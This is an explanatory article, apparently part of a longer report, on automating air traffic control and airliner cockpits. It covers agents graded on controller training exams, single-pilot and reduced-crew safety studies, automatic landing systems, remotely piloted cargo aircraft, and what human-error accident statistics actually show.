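The most informative test of whether software controls traffic well comes from Project Bluebird, a British project run by NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They used material from NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees to assess two agents, which are programs that issue clearances by themselves.

The course uses Medway, a fictional sector, and about 30 practice exercises. The researchers copied these into a simulator and let the agents run them as often as needed, but held back the exam exercises. In the exam, an instructor watched each agent control three half-hour scenarios and wrote a report on each. A separate assessor then gave an overall grade in each subject.

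One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from controller interviews and training material. The other, Falcon, describes each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights. It adjusts these points and heights repeatedly, keeping the changes that work best, until it finds an efficient plan that meets its safety conditions.

The table shows the overall grades that Carvell and colleagues reported.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
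|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | Safety, controlling, planning and coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved quickly after its developers changed it to look for conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. It still failed on safety, yet the assessors commented that it maintained separation throughout and that Falcon had no losses of separation.

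This is because a trainee must "ensure" separation as well as maintain it. Aircraft must stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions, and even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly.

Suppose the crew of aircraft C, at flight level 330, wants to climb to 370 while aircraft B crosses ahead at 350. The software predicts that C will be well above B before they meet, so it clears C directly to 370. But if C is heavier than expected, it will climb more slowly and could be passing through 350 just as B arrives. A careful controller would first clear C only to 340, which is 1,000 feet below B, and continue the climb after the two have passed. If the radio then failed, C would stay safely at 340.

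Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Software needs to ensure separation because, if it or its link to the aircraft fails, nothing can send a correction. A developer could argue that software needs less of this caution because it checks the traffic every few seconds and never gets distracted, but those advantages don't help during such a failure.

The grades seem reasonably consistent. In a separate check of 19 runs by trainees and agents, at least seven instructors scored each run. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, and they agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees. They could still have shared a preference for familiar methods, which may have lowered Falcon's grade for controlling because its solutions looked less like the ones NATS teaches.

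The exam also covers only the start of a controller's training. The agents sent instructions through software, so nobody tested them on radio communication, and they did not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors. Each assessment lasted 90 minutes. Avoiding a loss of separation for that long would be almost no evidence of how an agent would perform over years, so the assessors' review of the method was more useful than the outcome.

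### What Bluebird is trying next

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes another Bluebird agent, Mallard, that addresses the failure in safety directly. It works in airspace with fixed parallel lanes, so it only has to choose lanes, heights and speeds. When it finds a conflict, it tries a standard solution, such as moving the two aircraft to opposite outer lanes, and then simulates the whole sector again to check whether the change has caused a new conflict.

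Mallard sends nothing until a plan has passed several tests, including a simulation of up to an hour with different winds and slow responses by pilots. The simulation also covers 15 minutes without communication, in which every aircraft follows its last clearance. Aircraft C's direct climb to 370 should fail if the simulation allows for a heavy enough aircraft.

The results are preliminary. British controllers who reviewed Mallard's decisions found them similar to expert reasoning, and Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. The researchers have not yet graded it with the course that Hawk failed. The lanes make the problem easier, but a storm across them would remove much of that benefit.

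Bluebird has used recorded operational data to make its simulator more realistic, and from the start it planned trials with live traffic. In a shadow trial, an agent receives the same information as the working controller but cannot send anything to the aircraft. This exposes the agent to real weather, late requests and missing data without risk. But when the agent disagrees with the controller, the trial can't show what the agent's decision would have led to, because the aircraft follow the controller's clearances. The assessments published in January 2026 come from simulation, where the agents' own decisions determine what follows.

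### One controller and an assistant

DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre, has the more modest aim of letting one person instead of two run a sector, with the help of a virtual partner called the Digital Interactive Radar Controller (DIRC). *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, DLR's announcement for the trade fair Airspace World 2026, says that European controllers using DIRC handled up to 125 percent of declared sector capacity safely and efficiently.

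Declared capacity is the amount of traffic a centre says a sector can accept. If that were 40 flights an hour, the controller with DIRC would have handled 50. If that figure assumed a team of two handling 20 each, the controller would have handled two and a half times the usual share.

DLR's announcement describes the trials only as validation exercises with European controllers. It doesn't give the number of participants, the length of the runs or the measure of safety. A centre sets its declared capacity below what a good team can manage for a short time, so the obvious comparison would be with two controllers working without DIRC at the same 125 percent. The most important test would be to switch DIRC off at that level and see what the remaining controller could do.

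### Taking the traffic back

If software lets a sector accept more aircraft than people could handle, a person can't simply take over when the software fails. The FAA recognized this in 1981 and required that no failure, however large, should put crews or controllers in a situation beyond their capability.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows the difficulty. Assume that one controller can handle 15 aircraft, that each flight spends 12 minutes in the sector, that neighbouring sectors need 3 minutes to stop sending more, and that the controller needs 15 seconds to take in each aircraft's position, height and clearance.

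| Aircraft when the software stops | Pairs to keep apart | Time to look at each aircraft once | Time until only 15 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 4 minutes | – |
| 20 | 190 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 780 | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 60 | 1,770 | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |

With 40 aircraft, the controller needs ten minutes just to look at them all once. By then the first aircraft has flown 80 miles, and a pair like A and B has already lost separation. Better training would shorten that time a little, but it couldn't enable a person to keep track of all 780 pairs.

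The best protection is to make sure the controller doesn't have to act immediately. If every clearance were safe for 15 minutes without another instruction, as Mallard's test requires, all the aircraft in this example could leave the sector before any of them needed a new one. The standard that Hawk failed would therefore matter even more for software than for people.

This only works if the next sector has room for the aircraft, and that sector may run the same software with the same fault. The FAA's 1981 plan was to keep generating backup clearances and store them at neighbouring centres and radio sites, which could send them if a centre failed. The FAA also expected traffic to fall automatically to a level that controllers could manage with the equipment that still worked.

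Fail-safe clearances also use up airspace. While C waits at flight level 340, no other aircraft can use that level nearby. As traffic grows, fewer plans will pass a 15-minute test, and eventually the software will have to refuse more aircraft or accept riskier plans. Software would therefore add less capacity than it does in simulations without failures.

More often, the software would keep running and hand back a single conflict that it couldn't resolve. These would be the most difficult conflicts, and part of the available time would already be gone. With A and B, a controller who uses the radio must start speaking before minute 6. If the controller needs two minutes to understand the situation, the software has to hand the conflict over by minute 4, when it might still find a solution itself.

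EUROCONTROL claims that ARGOS will be able to bring controllers back into the loop when necessary. In the 2019 design, the software can show a controller why a flight is on a particular heading, what rate of climb it has assumed and whether two selected flights are free of conflict. This would save time with one or two flights, but EUROCONTROL's slides include no test of the claim for a whole sector. EUROCONTROL also concedes in them that a controller would be "barely in the loop" for basic traffic.

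Maastricht's approach should preserve skill better than constant monitoring, because controllers would keep working on complex flights. De Rooij and colleagues note that controllers reported losing skill when traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Hendrickx mentions that Maastricht used high-intensity simulator training to keep them competent. New controllers may have a harder time, because they would normally start with simple flights.

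A centre could also keep traffic at a level that people can handle, and use ARGOS only to reduce their workload. Controllers could then manage the handback, but the centre would have to employ nearly as many of them as before. If it used the spare time to accept more flights or to cut staff, it would get the savings, but its controllers could no longer handle all the traffic after a handback.

### How far Europe plans to go

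SESAR grades automation in the European ATM Master Plan, Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management. The 2020 edition uses six levels.

| Level | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Help to gather, exchange and analyse information |
| 1 | Also help to choose an action in some tasks |
| 2 | Also carry out some actions, but only when a person starts them |
| 3 | Start some actions itself |
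| 4 | Start most actions itself |
| 5 | Do everything, in all conditions, without an operator |

At level 3, some actions no longer need the controller's approval. The 2020 edition's target for completing its most automated phase was 2040, while the next edition, from the end of 2024, extends to 2045. AERA's history is a reason to treat these goals cautiously.

A single level also describes ARGOS poorly. Across the whole centre, the software would start only some actions, which suggests level 3. But at night it might handle a basic flight entirely while only giving advice on a complex flight nearby. A regulator would learn more by asking which flights the software controls and who could take back control of them.

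### What controllers fear and developers promise

*Back To The Future*, by the controllers' federation IFATCA, treats AERA as a warning. It presents AERA 3 as an attempt to replace "pesky and disruptive controllers" after the American strike of 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The dates don't quite support this, because the FAA's concept document is from March 1981, more than four months before the strike, and refers to a programme already under way. But IFATCA is right that the FAA wanted to reduce its need for people, since the document promises more traffic without any increase in manpower.

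The federation's demand that controllers keep final authority would rule out the Automated Airspace concept, at least for aircraft with a data link. Whether ARGOS could comply depends on what final authority means. ARGOS would violate the demand for every basic flight if controllers must approve each clearance, but it could comply if they only need to be able to take a flight back.

Maastricht's developers reply that automation is not a threat to controllers, whom they have involved from the beginning. Hendrickx's slogan is that controllers should concentrate on the challenging work and leave routine work to the machine. De Rooij and colleagues expect people to remain important for decades and say ARGOS is not meant to replace controllers completely.

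Controllers have some reason to doubt how long that promise will hold. The final stage of Maastricht's strategy is a completely autonomous system that supervises itself with the help of a few engineers. Controllers would have jobs handling the complex flights only until the software could handle those too. Until then, a right to take flights back would let controllers overrule the software, but they could do so in time only for flights they were watching.

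## Can airliners fly with one pilot or none?

Airlines have already removed most of the people who once worked in a cockpit. According to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*, two pilots now do the work of five crew members on a 1950s jet, with much more help from the aircraft. Clearer voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and navigation computers replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems, was the last to go, and large airliners still had one until the early 1980s, according to Key.Aero.

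After each of these changes, one pilot could still check a clearance that the other had accepted, but reducing the crew to one pilot would remove that check.

### The last dispute over crew size

Airliners have flown with one pilot before. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace how the American rules changed. In 1931 only aircraft that could carry 15 passengers or weighed 15,000 pounds needed a copilot, and most airliners were smaller. From 1948, any transport aircraft with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds needed a flight engineer. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload and approved the DC-9 and later the Boeing 737 for two pilots.

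The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, wanted a third person in the cockpit. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says Boeing required a cockpit crew of three on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. According to the task force's chronology, however, the FAA approved the 737 for a crew of two in 1967, and arbitrators and union contracts then added a third person at some airlines.

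In March 1981 President Reagan asked the task force whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming Boeing 757 and 767. ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that two pilots could be overloaded at busy moments, and that a third person could look for other aircraft, deal with distractions and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and most airlines replied that automation had left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored crew member distracted the pilots.

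The task force examined 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980, and classed 74 of them as crew-related.

| Accident rate | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Either side can cite the last two columns. Three-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per hour but more per departure, because their flights were about twice as long (1.8 hours against 0.9, judging by the ratio of the rates). The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. The fairest comparison, between 737s with two crew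 members and 737s with three, showed no significant difference.

Some evidence did favour the unions. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often. When three-person crews reported a near miss in which they had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person had spotted it first in 37 percent of cases. But these were voluntary reports, and three-person crews reported more near misses per departure. The task force concluded that two people were at least as safe as three, but with only 74 crew-related accidents to study, it could not have detected a small benefit from the third person.

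Later accident data did not support the unions' fears. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the generation of airliners that began with the two-pilot A320 in 1988 has a fatal loss-of-control rate 90 percent lower than the generation before. Airbus credits software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. Many of the older aircraft also had two pilots, so the figures don't isolate the effect of crew size, but flying still became safer without flight engineers. ALPA eventually accepted two-pilot crews.

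This precedent is weaker support for going from two pilots to one, because no other pilot would be aboard to take over if the only one became incapacitated. The task force found 59 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated in flight between 1971 and 1980. It knew of no resulting fatal accident on American scheduled airlines, and it credited training and procedures that let a remaining pilot take over.

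### Four ways to fly with fewer pilots

Proposals to reduce the cockpit crew differ in how far they go. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots fly the take-off and landing, but one rests during parts of the cruise. Single-pilot operation has one pilot for the whole flight. A remotely piloted aircraft has its pilot on the ground. In an aircraft without a pilot, software makes the decisions, though people may supervise it.

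| Arrangement | Who reads and accepts a clearance | Who loads it | Who cross-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | Both read it and one replies | One pilot | The other pilot |
| eMCO in cruise | The pilot at the controls | The same pilot | Nobody in the cockpit |
| Single pilot throughout | The only pilot | The same pilot | Software or an assistant on the ground, if the airline provides one |
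| Remote piloting | A pilot on the ground | The same pilot, over a data link | A second person on the ground, if there is one |
| No pilot | Software on board | The same software | Separate software or a supervisor on the ground |

If the only pilot awake on aircraft A sets the wrong height, the ground's check of the selected height can still catch the error. But if the pilot accepts flight level 370 when A is too heavy to reach it, the problem won't be visible from the ground until the climb slows. The flight management system, which has A's weight, would then have to do the check that a second pilot would have done.

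### What happens when one pilot sleeps?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the most thorough study of eMCO from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, which worked with Germany's DLR and others. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how two pilots handle about 25 situations, from a routine call to a fire, and examines what would change with one pilot resting for up to two and a half hours. It draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an A320 simulator tested fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up, and the one in an A350 simulator tested normal flight and failures.

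Incapacitation is the clearest danger. The report puts the chance that a pilot aged 55 to 65 will suddenly and completely collapse at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. At that rate, ten million hours a year with one pilot at the controls would produce about ten collapses a year. In an old simulator study, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation. Cameras and eye trackers can measure drowsiness, but NLR found no instrument that detects every kind of impairment as well as a colleague does.

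A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot became ill at a random moment, the next visit would come after 7.5 minutes on average. Aircraft A flies 60 miles in that time, and its conflict with B begins after 7.4 minutes. The controller would notice sooner that nobody was answering, but could not move A. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

The resting pilot may not be much help just after waking. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows, can last up to 35 minutes. Europe already lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, and its guidance then allows 20 minutes for recovery before that pilot takes control. In the simulator, pilots found it hard to keep to a fixed waiting time when something was going wrong, particularly if the waking pilot was the captain.

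The A320 experiment was more reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operation, even though the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. But few crews took part, and the second pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a team again.

After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. NLR assumes that an eMCO aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically, which would help both pilots. The one at the controls would still have to manage the first minutes alone.

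Losing the cross-check matters even when neither pilot is ill. In one simulated medical emergency, the lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the two pilots corrected the mistake together when the other returned. NLR identified no procedure or technology that could replace this cross-check in every situation. The choice of airport depends on the weather, the passenger's condition and the hospitals nearby, so it is much harder for software to check than a selected height.

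Workload was comfortable in routine cruise but could become high in a complex failure, though it varied a lot between crews. Pilots who woke their resting colleague as soon as a passenger's condition began to worsen had less to do at once than those who waited. An airline would therefore have to encourage pilots to wake a colleague for problems that might not become serious.

Toilet breaks are also a problem. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between toilet visits on average, but the planned rest period is two and a half hours. A pilot who can't wait either leaves the controls or calls a colleague who is still half asleep.

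eMCO could also make a deliberate act easier. In 2015 the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had been away for only a few minutes. Planned rest would leave each pilot alone for hours on every long flight, so regulators would have to decide whether the resting pilot could always get back in.

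NLR concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots. It might still be as safe in some cockpits. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to install, so the study could not test them. A manufacturer that wants the rules changed will have to supply evidence that eMCO is as safe with its systems.

### From fewer pilots to "smart cockpits"

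EASA had already become more cautious before NLR finished. Its 2023 rule-making project was meant to produce rules for eMCO. In January 2025 the agency changed the project's subject to "smart cockpits", advanced systems that could improve safety with both pilots still at the controls. According to Digi24, citing Politico, the change followed the arrival of a new executive director, Florian Guillermet. Patrick Ky, who ran the agency for ten years, had openly supported single-pilot operation.

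Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that EASA moved its decision back from 2027 to 2030. In June 2025 it also paused work on the eMCO rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* says EASA first wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and back up the pilot automatically. On that timetable, cockpit research is still under way in late 2026, two pilots are required, and a decision is more than three years away.

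Manufacturers have a reasonable case for continuing the research. An autopilot already flies the cruise, controlled rest already leaves one pilot in charge, and longer rest could make both pilots more alert for landing. Their eMCO aircraft would also follow TCAS orders automatically. The saving on long-haul crews is less certain, because NLR expected none unless regulators also relaxed limits on working hours. *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (AFM.aero, July 2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

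ALPA, which campaigns against single-pilot operation, replies that the second pilot does more than take over in an emergency. It says two pilots sitting side by side notice each other's gestures, small errors and declining concentration. NLR's sensors could not reliably detect these signs. The argument is weaker for routine tasks that software can check continuously.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions across Europe, welcomed EASA's caution but doubted it would last. Its president, Tanja Harter, pointed out that the new plan still mentioned one pilot in cruise. Pilots also cited a Turkish Airlines flight from Seattle to Istanbul in October 2024, on which a pilot died and the extra crew helped land the plane safely. That flight shows the value of spare pilots on a long route, but not how an aircraft designed for eMCO would have performed.

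Unions and manufacturers both have something to gain. The 1981 task force warned against assuming that unions care only about jobs or manufacturers only about profit, since an accident would harm them all. That warning is still sensible, but each side has to produce evidence.

### Does fatigue call for more automation or more rest?

In October 2026 the ECA published a survey of 7,200 pilots in 32 countries. AVweb (2026) reports that 76.8 percent said they had experienced at least one microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting seconds, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Almost a quarter said they flew when unfit without reporting it, and only 11.9 percent trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

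The survey probably overstates how common microsleeps are over a whole year. It covered the busy summer season, relied on pilots' memories and came from an association that campaigns on the subject. Tired pilots may also have been more likely to answer. These problems remain even though an outside consultancy wrote the report.

Even a much lower figure would still matter for a pilot flying alone. If microsleeps came at random, 76.8 percent would mean about one and a half per pilot in four weeks. For a pilot who flies 700 hours a year, that is about one every 37 flying hours, or one in every 15 solo periods of two and a half hours. The real pattern would be less even, because some pilots nod off repeatedly and others never do. Most lapses end within seconds, but a pilot flying alone would have no colleague to notice one that lasted longer.

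NLR's simulator results support the same conclusion. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They were also bored. Automating more of the work in cruise could make this worse.

But eMCO would give pilots more time to sleep. On a 12-hour flight with ten hours of cruise, three pilots resting one at a time each get 3 hours and 20 minutes off. Two pilots taking turns under eMCO would each get five hours, though waking and briefing would use up part of each break. Each pilot would also have to stay alert alone for five hours in total.

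Fatigue is therefore an argument for more rest and for certain kinds of automation. Better rosters and protection for pilots who report fatigue would address its causes. A drowsiness alarm, an automatic emergency descent and automatic responses to TCAS would reduce its consequences. All of these measures would help a crew of two, and none requires leaving one pilot alone. To justify leaving one pilot alone in cruise, a manufacturer would have to show that the extra sleep prevents more errors at landing than flying alone causes in cruise.

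### Aircraft that can land themselves

A single-pilot airliner would need a way to land if the pilot collapsed. Airliners have made automatic landings since the 1960s, but the pilots choose the runway, prepare the approach and monitor the landing. An emergency system would have to do all of this itself.

Some small aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a six-seat turboprop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts automatically when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport by comparing runways, weather, terrain and fuel, sends an emergency code and broadcasts its plan over the radio in a synthetic voice. It then lands the aircraft, brakes and shuts down the engine.

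Garmin's Autoland system made its first complete landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, the system switched itself on, and they let it continue to a safe landing. The aircraft broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator said both pilots were conscious. The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but it did not have to replace an unconscious pilot, and one success is little evidence of how often it would fail.

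Airbus has tested some of the same functions on a much larger aircraft. By 2020 an A350 had used cameras to taxi, take off and land automatically with pilots on board. In 2023 the company began testing automatic emergency diversions in a project called DragonFly. An airliner needs a longer runway than a King Air and has fewer suitable airports, and hundreds of passengers may need to evacuate after it lands.

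Autoland also doesn't have to cooperate with a controller, which is the hardest part of routine flying. It announces where it is going but does not take instructions, so the controller moves all other aircraft out of the way. This works for one aircraft in an emergency but would not work if every aircraft in a sector needed the same treatment.

### Cargo without a crew

Cargo companies are the most likely first users of larger uncrewed aircraft, because they have no passengers to reassure. The American company Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that carries parcels to small airports. In November 2023 it flew one in California with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. Earlier that year, the FAA had accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plan, which sets out what the company must prove. The company was still working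 through the plan at the end of 2025.

China has gone further, certifying smaller aircraft that fly with no pilot on board. Its regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, an electric aircraft that carries two passengers, in October 2023, and AutoFlight's CarryAll, a two-tonne cargo aircraft, in March 2024. These aircraft make short, low flights, often on fixed routes, and can land within minutes if something breaks, whereas an airliner over the Atlantic may be three hours from a runway.

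### Who answers the controller?

A controller might notice nothing unusual when talking to a remote pilot. The aircraft's radio receives the controller's call and relays it over the command link to the pilot on the ground, and the pilot's answer returns the same way. If the link uses a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, each direction takes roughly a quarter of a second. The total delay of half a second is harmless when the pilot is accepting a climb, but on a busy frequency it makes people more likely to talk over each other.

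An aircraft without a pilot could answer a CPDLC message by itself. When "climb to 370" arrived, its software would check the aircraft's weight and weather radar, then reply WILCO or UNABLE. If it accepted the climb, it would pass the altitude to the autopilot. This would prevent misread numbers and forgotten settings, but the software would still have to catch wrong waypoints.

Voice is harder for software to handle because controllers use it for urgent instructions and for questions with no fixed format, such as how far left a crew needs to turn to avoid a storm. Software would have to interpret many accents over a noisy radio and detect when it had failed to do so. Otherwise, every control centre would need a data link fast enough for urgent messages, and today's CPDLC does not guarantee that speed.

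### When the link fails

A remotely piloted aircraft must have a plan for losing its pilot. The details vary, but the usual sequence is:

1. The aircraft detects that the command link has been silent for too long and changes its transponder code. In the United States the code is 7400.
2. It continues on its last clearance for an agreed time.
3. It follows a route stored before the flight to an airport where it can land by itself.
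4. Meanwhile, the remote pilot telephones the control centre and confirms what the aircraft will do.

Crewed aircraft have a similar rule for radio failure. Under ICAO's standards, an aircraft under radar control keeps its last assigned height and speed for seven minutes and then returns to its flight plan. The controller can't direct the aircraft but can predict its path and move other traffic out of its way.

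Suppose A is remotely piloted and loses its link at minute 2, before the controller has sent the climb. A stays at flight level 350, and the controller has B climb instead. If A had already accepted the climb, it would have to continue to flight level 370, because the controller would have planned other traffic around that. The stored plan therefore has to change every time the aircraft accepts a new clearance.

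This doesn't work if A and B depend on the same satellite service and it fails. Both then keep flying at 350, and the controller can't move either. They would still miss each other by 2.9 miles, but another pair might not, and TCAS would be the only remaining protection. An airline with hundreds of remotely piloted aircraft would need at least two links that don't share a satellite, a ground station or a supplier.

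The stored plan can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have turned back to its base, but a software fault prevented it. Operators regained control about half an hour later, after it had flown 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington.

Remote piloting still requires a highly automated aircraft. If the link to the operator can fail at any point, the aircraft must be able to finish the flight and land without help, which is most of what a pilotless aircraft has to do. An aircraft that handles clearances on board can still follow the controller's instructions after losing contact with its operator.

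## Do people in the chain prevent more accidents than they cause?

Supporters of automation often argue that removing people would make flying safer as well as cheaper, because human error plays a part in most accidents and software doesn't get tired or distracted. Uber used this argument when it was planning air taxis. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart et al., 2019), reports that the company called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and concluded that moving to full autonomy as soon as possible would be safest.

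### What the 80 percent counts

Holbrook and colleagues write that human error is "implicated in up to 80%" of aviation accidents, a weaker claim than the common one that it causes 80 percent of them. In 2000 the psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann attributed 70 to 80 percent of accidents at least partly to human error. Boeing also used the 80 percent figure in 2007, but it counted mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as pilots, and an aircraft without pilots would still need mechanics.

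The percentage also depends on what counts as an error. The FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, a 2013 study of how crews use automated flight systems, comes from a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers. They found an error in flying by hand, such as failing to watch the aircraft's speed, in over 60 percent of the accident reports they reviewed. The 1981 task force on crew size classed only 32 percent of the accidents it examined as crew-related. Categories can also overlap. An accident involves both a malfunction and a human error if a sensor failure disconnects the autopilot and the pilot then mishandles the aircraft.

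Investigators may also blame whoever acted last. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) argue in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* that pilots are often the last line of defence, so an investigator who works backwards from a crash tends to find fault with them. But an earlier mistake by a designer may have been just as necessary for the crash.

The share of accidents caused by human error would not show how dangerous people are, even if every accident were classified correctly. Suppose a million flights produce ten accidents, five from human error and five from engine failure. If better engines prevent four of the engine failures, the human share rises from 50 to 83 percent, although people make no more mistakes than before.

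### The flights that people saved

Accident files also leave out the flights that people saved. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with the Second World War, when Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes.

The best data on ordinary flights come from line audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and record problems and how the crew handles them. In the audits that the FAA's working group used, malfunctions posed a threat on 20 percent of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60 percent. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight management system.

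Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at 2 in 10 million. If human error plays a part in 80 percent of those accidents, it contributes to roughly 1.6 of them per 10 million flights. Over those 10 million flights, crews handle about 2 million malfunctions. Suppose that removing the pilots prevented all 1.6 accidents. Flying would still become more dangerous if more than one in 1.25 million of those malfunctions then caused a fatal accident.

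Many malfunctions are minor, and software could handle a lot of them. But the calculation also favors software by counting the errors of mechanics and designers as if they would disappear along with the pilots.

The working group found that malfunctions were a factor in 15 percent of accidents, which is no higher than their rate on ordinary flights. This suggests that crews manage nearly all of them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because observers on ordinary flights record small faults that accident investigators would leave out.

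The same audits recorded pilots giving up safety margins. When an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, airlines normally want the crew to abandon it and try again. Crews did so in only 3 percent of unstable approaches. In 87 percent they landed within all limits, and in the other 10 percent they landed safely but outside some limit, for example slightly far down the runway. The pilots were nearly always right that they could land. Of the crews who abandoned the approach, 98 percent exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

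Holbrook's team also asked 21 airline pilots and 12 tower controllers how they deal with unexpected events. Ten of the controllers said that in every session at their position they adapted at least once to keep operations running safely. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that written procedures did not cover. But the researchers had just given the controllers a presentation on this kind of behaviour, which probably encouraged them to report it.

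Flight recordings gave the team some independent evidence. They trained software on flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet and flights that were not, so that it could recognise the warning signs. In one recording, the estimated risk was high until the pilot selected a lower speed, then fell sharply. The pilot had prevented a problem, though being too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than an accident.

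*How Do Different Knowledge Frameworks Help Us Learn from Aviation Line Observations?* (Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook, 2021) examines ways to learn from observers' records. Sarter and colleagues quote a pilot from a 2020 interview study who listens to the cabin crew's calls and so learned early about a passenger's medical problem. Research like this explains how people keep small problems from growing, but the number of accidents they prevent is still unknown.

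Sarter and colleagues also examined 14 flights on which the crew prevented a worse outcome. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The pilots, helped by a training captain travelling as a passenger, steered by giving one wing engine more power than the other. The aircraft crashed while landing at Sioux City, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. The NTSB had other DC-10 pilots try the same technique in a simulator and concluded that a successful landing on a runway was impossible.

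Studying only flights that crews handled well is as misleading as studying only those they handled badly. Sarter and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing engine emergencies with different outcomes. On TransAsia flight 235 in 2015, one engine lost power and a pilot shut down the working one. The aircraft crashed in Taipei, killing 43 people.

### Whose mistakes do people correct?

Supporters of removal reply, with good reason, that people cause many of the problems they are praised for solving. In 2001 Air Transat flight 236 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic. Mechanics had fitted a mismatched part, which led to a leak, and the crew made the fuel loss worse by sending more fuel to the leaking engine. The pilots then glided to the Azores and landed with all 306 people alive.

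Whether catching a mistake is a reason to keep someone in the chain depends on who made the mistake. Controllers over the North Atlantic stop many aircraft from leaving their cleared routes after crews misread a text message or fail to load it. If software reliably read and loaded those messages, the controllers would have fewer such mistakes to catch. But design faults would remain if the pilots were removed. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up suddenly near Perth because its software used data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The manuals had no specific instructions for this, but the crew recovered and landed safely.

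Removing a person therefore reduces accidents only if

E > R + N

E is the number of accidents the person's own errors cause. R is the number the person prevents by correcting problems that would still occur if the person were removed, and N is the number the replacement causes. Accident files give a rough idea of E but very little information about R, and N stays uncertain until the replacement has been in service for years.

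Today's airliners would almost certainly have more accidents if nobody were flying them. Nobody yet knows whether aircraft designed to fly without pilots would have more accidents than today's airliners have with them.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the official report.

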